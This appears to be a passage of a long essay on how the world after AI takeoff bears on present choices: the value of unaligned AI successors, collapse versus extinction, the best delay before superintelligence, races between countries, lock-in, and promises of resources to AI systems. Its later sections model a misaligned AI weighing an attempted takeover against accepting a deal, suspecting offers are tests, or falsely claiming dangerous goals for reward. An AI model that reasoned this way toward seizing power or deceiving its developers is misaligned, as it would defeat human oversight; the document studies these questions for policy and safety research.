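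Christiano was very unsure how much value unaligned AI would produce. If forced to guess, he would say it would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to align it, but he thought further reflection could reduce this to zero or raise it above 90%. Programmes P and D in the example are equal if a takeover loses half as much as extinction, so his best guess would favour P and a figure above 90% would favour D.

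Christiano distinguished between an AI that deserves moral concern and one whose goals would produce a good future. We might owe a conscious AI decent treatment and still have good reason not to give it control of the universe. He was particularly worried that companies would make AI systems that are good at seeming sympathetic. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) quotes a passage in which he compared AI to corporations as well as to children. He argued that people who imagine AI making strange new art throughout the galaxy should also imagine "automated PepsiCo" maximising something like profit.

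But Christiano thought that some unaligned AI systems would be good successors. In his thought experiment, people simulate the evolution of an alien civilisation, then let the aliens out to run the real world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, which might be better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. To avoid rewarding selfish civilisations, people could first test whether the aliens would hand over their own world in the same way. Readers objected that predicting how an alien civilisation would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano considered the method implausible, but he wanted to show that a future shaped by AI could be good even if no one had designed the AI's goals, and that it was urgent to find out which AI systems would be good successors. He still preferred aligned AI because it would give people time to think before making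 an irreversible choice.

Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that, for a total utilitarian, a future run by unaligned AI might be about as good as one run by humans. One of his reasons is that the AI systems would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it may also arise in complex AI. He adds that AI systems learn largely from human writing, so their goals are likely to draw on human ideas about what is valuable. Even if a goal seems arbitrary, satisfying it can be good for whoever has it, as when a person enjoys owning an expensive watch.

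Barnett also argues that humans would not do especially well by utilitarian standards. Few people are total utilitarians who want to create as many happy beings as possible. He expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AI systems that work for them are conscious would then depend mostly on whether conscious or unconscious systems are cheaper to run, as it would if AI were in charge.

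Yudkowsky and Soares take nearly the opposite view in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their best guess is that superintelligent AI would not need consciousness to work efficiently, just as the chess computer Deep Blue did not need to feel pain when it was losing. An AI that started out conscious might remove its consciousness if it didn't value it. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at well below 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower. They also think happiness alone would not be enough, and would regard galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure as a tragedy compared with a future of varied lives and relationships.

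The evidence from octopuses is relevant, but it only shows what evolution did with nerve cells, and engineers can build minds in other ways. Training on human text is better evidence that an AI would understand human values than that it would share them, as Barnett partly concedes. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know whether the most efficient kind of reflective thought is conscious. An AI civilisation could also be worse than nothing. One of Barnett's readers suggested that fear and stress might help intelligent machines work and therefore be common among them.

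The two sides also compare AI with different human futures. Barnett considers what people would probably do with their wealth, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe a future people would choose if things went well. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, a typical human future 0.10, and an AI future 0.08. An AI takeover would then lose only a fifth of the value people would otherwise have produced, mostly because they would have produced so little. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point would add 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 in expected value. If people have an 80% chance of keeping control, raising the value of the human future from 0.10 to 0.11 would add 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is 40 times as much. So a total utilitarian who accepts Barnett's comparison might have strong reasons to improve how people use their control, for example by encouraging moral reflection.

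The first commenter on Barnett's post argued that total utilitarians should still support alignment, because people could hand the universe to AI later if that turned out to be better. Suppose an AI future is equally likely to be worth nothing or 1.2 times as much as a human one. If people keep control, find out which is true and act on it, the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1. If AI takes over now, it is 0.6. Barnett replied that this assumes human values are special, and another commenter explained that waiting is useful only if whoever controls the resources will make reasonable choices. If people have only a 10% chance of acting on what they learn, keeping control is worth 1.01, barely more than the 1 it would be worth if they could never hand over power. That is still much more than 0.6, so the main reason for alignment in this example is the danger that the AI future will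 be worthless.

Barnett compares three moral views:

| What matters | Aligning AI | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing, whoever has it | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI poses more than a negligible risk to the species |
| People alive now or soon | Clearly good | Probably bad if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 3 |

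The value of an AI civilisation hardly affects the case for preventing a takeover on the second and third views, but it might decide whether to prevent one on the first. This consideration seems to have influenced at least one reader, who wrote that "misaligned AI not being clearly bad" was one reason he had been moving from AI safety towards animal welfare.

How much the value of an AI civilisation matters also depends on Riché's hypotheses. If an asteroid killed everyone, aliens could use the resources we left behind. An expanding AI might take those resources first, so one of Christiano's readers argued that an AI civilisation with no value could be much worse than nuclear extinction. The table uses Riché's figure of 84% and assumes that an AI would keep aliens out completely. Losses are shares of *V*.

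| How well aliens would use resources compared with us | Extinction without AI | Takeover by a worthless AI | Takeover by an AI worth 25% as much as us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Half as well | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Equally well | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With Christiano's estimate of 25%, extinction without AI is worse than a takeover if the aliens would produce nothing of value, but much less bad if they would do as well as us. The order changes when *k* is about 0.3. A total utilitarian choosing between preventing pandemics and preventing AI takeover might therefore need to know about both AI successors and aliens, and at present she would have to guess about both.

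### Disasters that some people survive

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all future lives. This seems right if the survivors of the first war would recover, but otherwise the two wars are much closer in how bad they are.

*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* shows how a population's recovery from a disaster could depend on why people have children. In one model, family size depends on culture, not wealth. A disaster that kills half of humanity then leaves the population permanently half as large as it would otherwise have been. One that kills 99% loses 99% of future lives, so preventing extinction does no more good per death avoided than preventing a smaller disaster. In a second model, natural resources limit the population.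 Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population returns to its limit. Preventing extinction is then uniquely valuable, because extinction is the only disaster from which the population can't recover.

But restoring the population may not be enough. A set of models on the Effective Altruism Forum follows civilisation through several stages, from a struggle for survival through farming and industry to settlements around other stars. At each stage, civilisation can advance, collapse to an earlier stage or die out. The models are meant to estimate how a collapse changes the chance of eventually reaching the stars, even if people rebuild and collapse several times first.

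A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a civilisation like ours has a probability *q* of settling other stars, a probability *c* of collapsing, and otherwise dies out. After a collapse, survivors return to our present stage with probability *b*, and their prospects are then the same as ours are now. The overall chance of success, *S*, satisfies

*S* = *q* + *cbS*, so *S* = *q*/(1 − *cb*)

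If *q* is 0.5, *c* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.9, the chance of success is about 78%. After a collapse it falls to 0.9 × 78%, or about 70%. A collapse therefore loses a tenth as much as extinction would.

But each civilisation may make things harder for the next by using up fuel and minerals. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* discusses this problem, including the possibility that a single collapse could prevent people from ever settling the stars. Suppose the second civilisation has only a 25% chance of success and no third one follows. Our chance is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 59%, and it falls to 22.5% after a collapse. A collapse therefore loses 62% of what extinction would, so preventing collapse would be better than preventing extinction if the same money reduced the probability of collapse by at least 1.7 times as much.

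The cause of the collapse could matter too. A pandemic would leave machines and mines intact, while a nuclear war might destroy many of them. For a total utilitarian, the prospects for recovery can therefore affect how bad collapse is compared with extinction and which kinds of collapse to prevent first. Recovery matters much less on a person-affecting view, since a disaster that kills 99% of people is nearly as bad for those now alive as one that kills everyone, whatever their descendants rebuild.

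These models also depend on when advanced AI will arrive. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* suggests that other disasters might destroy more expected value than AI if human-level AI is much more than a decade away and the yearly risk of those disasters is high enough. A commenter thought this unlikely and asked for a calculation showing which assumptions would make it true. If AI takes control permanently within a few years, people will have no chance to rebuild, and a gradual fuel shortage will hardly matter.

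## Present choices that turn on the world after takeoff

Whether to delay advanced AI is probably the most important present choice that depends on the world after takeoff. Researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer, but many people who might have lived much longer with AI's help would die in the meantime. To decide how long to wait, we need some idea of how much longer those people would have lived.

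### How long a delay is worth

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would then give people more years on average than never launching it, provided that the chance of it killing everyone was below

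1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If it failed to stop ageing and added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

People could also launch it later. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of disaster at launch starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research continues. The yearly risk of death from other causes is *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ afterwards. The delay that gives people the most years of life on average is

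*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is negative, they should launch immediately. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months. The table applies the same formula to other life expectancies and to an initial risk of 50%.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
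|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 200 years | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 10,000 years | 5 months | 9.1 years |

Learning whether superintelligence would stop ageing could therefore shorten the best delay from a decade to a few months, but learning whether people would then live for 1,400 or 10,000 years would hardly change it. The speed of industrial growth matters here only if it affects medicine.

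How good life would be after launch can also affect the best time to launch, up to a point. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% of its value each year, and people discount future years by 3% a year. Bostrom finds that they should wait 29 years if life after launch would be no better than it is now, but should launch immediately if it would be twice as good. Whether life would be 1,000 or 10,000 times better makes little difference, because at that level the best time to launch depends almost entirely on people's chance of living to see it.

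The best delay also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which researchers can start measuring today. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting would achieve too little. It is 2.6 years if the risk falls by 50% a year, but less than 10 months if it falls by 99% a year, because the research is soon finished.

The best length of delay can also depend on how many people would survive an AI takeover. Suppose the risk of takeover starts at 40% and falls by a tenth each year. If a takeover would kill everyone, the best delay is a little over 7 years. If it would kill half of all people, as Greenblatt guesses, and the rest would live for 1,400 years, the best delay is 8 months. But if the survivors would live for only another 40 years, the best delay is again about 7 years. So how an AI system would treat the survivors can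 matter more to this choice than how many there would be.

A medical breakthrough could make a long delay much more attractive. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. He does not estimate how likely this is, though the probability could change his conclusion. The scenario also suggests that people who want a long delay could fund research on ageing.

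### Who the delay is for

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Another reader noticed that the simplest version of the model would also favour killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

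Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. A reply in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, apparently his, adds that he would not endorse this moral view all things considered.

People now alive also have different interests from one another. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 4 years for someone who expects to live another 60 years, and no delay for someone who expects another 10. He argues that giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

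For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the main danger of waiting to deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) is that something else will cause human extinction first. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, people should keep waiting as long as each extra year reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk it adds from other causes. If the other risks come to 0.1% a year and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 29 years, by which time the risk from AI would be just under 1%.

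Like the choice between programmes P and D, this result doesn't depend on the size of the future, but it does depend on the worth of AI successors. If an AI civilisation would produce 80% as much value as a human one, the best delay falls from 29 years to about 14.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that larger risks would be rational for selfish people who want to survive. Sharing safety techniques with them might therefore not make everyone safer, because it could lower the risk to a level that they would accept but others would not.

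### Being able to slow down

The best time to pause may be just before launch. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a nearly finished system, because they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. The easiest improvements would come in the first weeks or months. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach this stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

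Testing can also let developers avoid fixing the length of the pause in advance. In one of Bostrom's models, developers begin by considering seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, so their average estimate is 50%. A system with a 20% risk of disaster, for example, has a 20% chance of failing each test. If safety didn't improve in the meantime, passing one test would lower the average estimate to about 20%, while failing would raise it to about 80%. The developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

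But the test is worth nothing if competition would force them to launch whatever the result. People who disagree about when to pause can therefore agree that the ability to pause would be useful. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Willison (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked for preparation and did not call for a slowdown now.

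Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that developers may have to slow down so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone slow down. Whether developers are in this position depends partly on what the winner would gain.

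Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to race or pause, and the future is worth 100 units if there is no disaster. If both pause, the risk of disaster is 10% and they share the future equally, so each can expect 45 units. If both race, the risk is 20% and each can expect 40. If only one races, the risk is also 20%, but that country gets more than half of the future.

If AI technology spreads so quickly that the winner gets only 55 units, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 55 = 44, so neither country gains by breaking an agreement to pause, although each still has to trust the other to keep it. If the winner gets 90 units, racing alone is worth 72, and the agreement will probably fail unless someone can enforce it. Breaking the agreement becomes worthwhile when the winner gets more than about 56 units. These numbers are made up, but they show why diplomats negotiating a pause might need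 to know how the economy would work after takeoff.

Pauses can also do harm. Bostrom worries that developers might move to less careful countries, that an exemption for national security might shift the work to the military, or that a temporary pause might become permanent. Algorithms and computer hardware might keep improving during a pause, making progress dangerously fast once the pause ended.

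Researchers disagree about whether a slower approach to AGI would be safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead or what the technology can do. Miles Brundage argues that racing leads developers to cut corners, which could end in accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument is strongest if countries would be less likely to fight once AGI had arrived. Evidence that AGI would let one country dominate the others would weaken her argument.

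### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could come to dominate without fighting anyone. In an ordinary economy, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. But if AI can do all the work, a larger economy might be able to build more workers and make more discoveries, and so grow faster than a smaller one. In a simple model, output at time *t* is

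*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the speed of growth. Suppose one country begins with 60% of world output, the rest of the world has 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology. By the time the country's output has grown tenfold, it has 86% of the total. When its output has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

A country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has only about a quarter, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States might reach about 70% if AI raised its share as much as industrialisation raised Britain's, and it and its allies together already have more than half.

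A country that stopped trading would also have to replace everything it used to import, such as the machines that make computer chips. Forethought considers a case in which this cuts everyone's output to a third. That would be a terrible loss today, but a country whose economy doubled every few weeks would recover within months.

Copying is the hardest problem for a country that wants to pull ahead. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. A superintelligent system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. Forethought thinks the most likely ways for a country or bloc to pull ahead are through an alliance that tries to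 keep AI from authoritarian countries, as it already does with some chips, and through a small group that seizes power and wants to dominate.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought secrets would be much easier to keep when AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know enough to leak them. In that case even a small country might outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a similar disagreement between people who expect rivals to catch up eventually and those who think an early leader in AGI could stay ahead permanently.

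The faster industry grows, the more a head start matters. If two countries follow the same growth path, a six-month head start makes the leader's industry 1.4 times as large as the other's when machinery doubles every year, and 64 times as large when it doubles every month. A government that expects monthly doublings therefore has much more reason to race, or to negotiate before anyone gets ahead, than one that expects yearly doublings and has time to copy its rival.

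The same is true of companies. Forethought imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and buys $1 trillion of buildings and machinery, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. After nine months, the company would have $512 trillion if its stock doubled every month, but only $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. Better forecasts of robot doubling times, particularly for the period soon after takeoff, would therefore help officials decide how closely to watch AI companies.

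### Agreements about space

A country's lead on Earth might not last, because others would gradually catch up once it could no longer find better technology. But Forethought points out that the leading country could make its lead permanent by taking most of the solar system's resources first. Nearly all of the Sun's energy misses Earth, so if a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of that energy, other countries could copy all of its technology and still remain far behind. It is unclear whether being first would let a country claim a larger share of these resources than its share of world output.

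Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share space before they know who will be ahead. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with 90% of the solar system, with the other getting 10%. If the benefit to each grows with the square root of its share, the gamble is worth 0.63 to each on average and an equal division is worth 0.71, so both should want an agreement now. Once one country knows it will get 90%, a share worth 0.95 to it, it has no selfish reason to sign.

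The agreement is useful only if the leader will keep it even when nobody can enforce it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but a country with overwhelming power could ignore it. Governments might design the AI systems that run their space industries to follow the agreement, and let each other inspect those systems before launch. Forethought suggests that AI might help countries make binding commitments, but nobody has shown how to do this at such a scale.

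An alliance might also hold back from leaving other countries behind because its members fear being next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Partners who foresee this might prefer a rule against any group outgrowing the rest. The argument is weaker for a single country, because its government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

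An agreement between human governments will achieve little if AI systems take control before any of this happens. Such an agreement matters most to people who expect humans to stay in charge through a very fast industrial explosion. A diplomat who learned that growth would be slow, or that technology would spread within weeks, could reasonably postpone work on space and do something else.

### Leaving later problems to wiser successors

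Diplomats could also leave the problem to their successors because people who come through takeoff safely will have superintelligent advisers who could do centuries of research in a few years, and will know much more about the problems they face. An hour of human work today on space law or the rights of AI systems may therefore add almost nothing to what their successors could do. On this view, people now should concentrate on surviving takeoff and staying in control, and leave everything else until afterwards.

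MacAskill and Moorhouse reply in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people cannot always leave these problems to future AI systems. They argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force people to make many important decisions quickly. Their examples include decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships supported by AI, races to claim resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings. Some of these decisions might be hard to reverse, and people might have to make them before they had good advice from AI.

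In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how such a decision could last. Human institutions change partly because people die, disagree and forget. AGI could run an institution without these problems and keep an exact description of the goals its founders gave it. The researchers argue that such an institution could probably pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

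Copying makes lock-in more plausible than it sounds. Suppose an institution stores 21 copies of its goals, compares them once a year and replaces any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, the chance that most of them are ever corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 30,000 over a trillion years. Rebellion, outside attack or a flaw shared by all the copies would be much more likely to end the institution. Lock-in is therefore more likely if one group has no serious rivals, so whether a country can outgrow the rest matters here too.

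It still makes sense to defer many problems. Nobody needs to decide today how to divide distant galaxies if no one can reach them for centuries and no earlier decision will settle who gets them. But a company may soon have to decide whose instructions its most capable AI system will follow. If that system later helps a small group take power, wiser successors may never be able to correct the mistake.

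Which problems we can leave for later may depend on the order of events after takeoff. Suppose a year of work on space agreements would raise the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points if countries begin claiming resources before they have trustworthy AI advice, and would do nothing otherwise. The expected gain is 1 percentage point if there is a 50% chance that the claims come first, but only 0.1 points if there is a 5% chance. If a year of work on AI safety would raise the chance of an equally good outcome by half a point, the space work is the better choice only if the chance that claims come first is above 25%. Temporary rules could help when nobody knows the order. For example, a ban on claims that expires after 20 years would keep the choice open until better advice was available.

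### Promises to AI systems

People could also try to make deals with AI systems that do not share their goals. A developer might promise such a system a share of the resources available after takeoff if it reveals its goals, helps with safety research or refrains from seizing power. The world after takeoff could be so rich that keeping even a generous promise would take little from anyone else.

Suppose an AI system expects an attempted takeover to succeed with probability *s*, in which case it would get everything. It thinks people will keep their promise with probability *k*. If it gets nothing when a takeover or promise fails, it should accept a share *b* of all resources when

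*k* × *u*(*b*) > *s* × *u*(1)

Here *u* measures how much the AI system values a given share of resources. With *s* at 10% and *k* at 50%, a system that values every unit of resources equally would need more than 20% of everything. But if the value of a share rises only with its tenth root, a ten-millionth would be enough. In the solar system, that is more than 200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Researchers who want to make such deals therefore need to find out how AI systems value very large amounts of resources. This also affects whether those systems would spare people after a takeover.

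No offer can work if *k* is less than *s*, since the most that people can offer is everything. Making a promise believable may therefore matter more than making it generous. Believability is hard to achieve because developers routinely test AI systems in invented situations, so a system has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. A company could reserve a communication channel that it never uses for deception. It could also keep small promises to present systems, which would give later systems evidence about how it behaves.

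Legal rights for AI systems could make promises to them more credible. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. But a court can enforce a promise only if it still has power after takeoff, and a company cannot promise resources that a government will control. The developer would also have to keep a copy of the system, or a clear record of what it wanted, so that someone could pay it later.

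A developer would have to be careful not to reward threats. If systems that admit to dangerous goals receive more than harmless ones, even a harmless system has a reason to claim to be dangerous. A system might also do something terrible with the resources it is given, so a promise of resources should rule out some uses.

Even so, a small offer could be worthwhile. Suppose promising away a thousandth of future resources would reduce the risk of a takeover that destroys all value from 20% to 19%. The gain is 0.01 of the future's value, while the promise gives up only 0.81 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0008 of it on average. The offer would no longer be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by less than about a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers could begin to estimate its effect by making similar offers to current systems, although these might behave very differently from systems that could seize power.

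### Bets, loans and savings

A person who expects AI to transform the world soon has little to gain from an ordinary bet on it, because if she wins she may be dead, or so rich that the money hardly matters. Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, encountered this problem when discussing bets with Kokotajlo. The solution is for the sceptic to pay first and for the believer to pay back more if the world is still ordinary several years later.

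Suppose a believer thinks there is a 60% chance that money will be useless to her in four years, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 10%. The sceptic lends her $10,000 now. If he could otherwise earn 5% a year, he should ask for at least $13,506 back in four years, to cover the lost interest and the 10% chance that the repayment is useless to him. Ignoring what she could earn on the money, the believer should be willing to repay up to $25,000, because she thinks she will probably never have to.

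But if a bank will lend her $10,000 at 5%, she would owe it only $12,155 after four years. She should take the loan unless the bank charges more than about 7.8% a year. Refusing to bet is weak evidence that someone doubts her own forecast, because she might already be able to borrow more cheaply or might have no use for extra money before takeoff.

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply similar reasoning to whole economies in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People save less if they expect to die soon, and also if they expect to be much richer later. Borrowers then have to offer more interest to attract savings. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

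interest rate = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is how much people discount the future, *h* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *ρ* is 1%, *g* is 2%, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8%. Without that risk, growth of 20% a year would raise it to 21%. Low long-term interest rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither extinction nor explosive growth soon. Investors could be wrong, and anyone who thinks they are has another reason to borrow.

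For an individual, the decision to save also depends on who benefits from the growth. Suppose someone thinks that in ten years there is a 20% chance she will be dead, a 40% chance she will be ten times richer and a 40% chance she will be about as rich as now. If an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to her when she is ten times richer, a dollar in ten years is worth on average

0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.44

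of a dollar today. Her savings would have to more than double over the ten years, by growing about 8.6% a year, to be worth the wait.

But rapid growth might also bring much higher returns. If her investments earned 5% a year in an ordinary world and 30% a year in an industrial explosion, each dollar she saved would be worth about 1.2 dollars today, so saving would be slightly better than spending. If the explosion enriched only people who owned machines, and she was no richer than now apart from her savings, each dollar saved would be worth about 6 dollars today. She can't use a forecast of total output alone to work out which case to expect. She would need to know whether investors would still own what they had bought, whether people without jobs would receive a share of the new wealth, and how likely she was to be alive to spend it.

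A charitable foundation can spend its money now, or invest it and give later. Money for preventing an AI takeover is useful only before the point of no return, so high investment returns after that point are no reason to save it. If the foundation instead wants to help people who survive takeoff but own nothing, investing first might be better.
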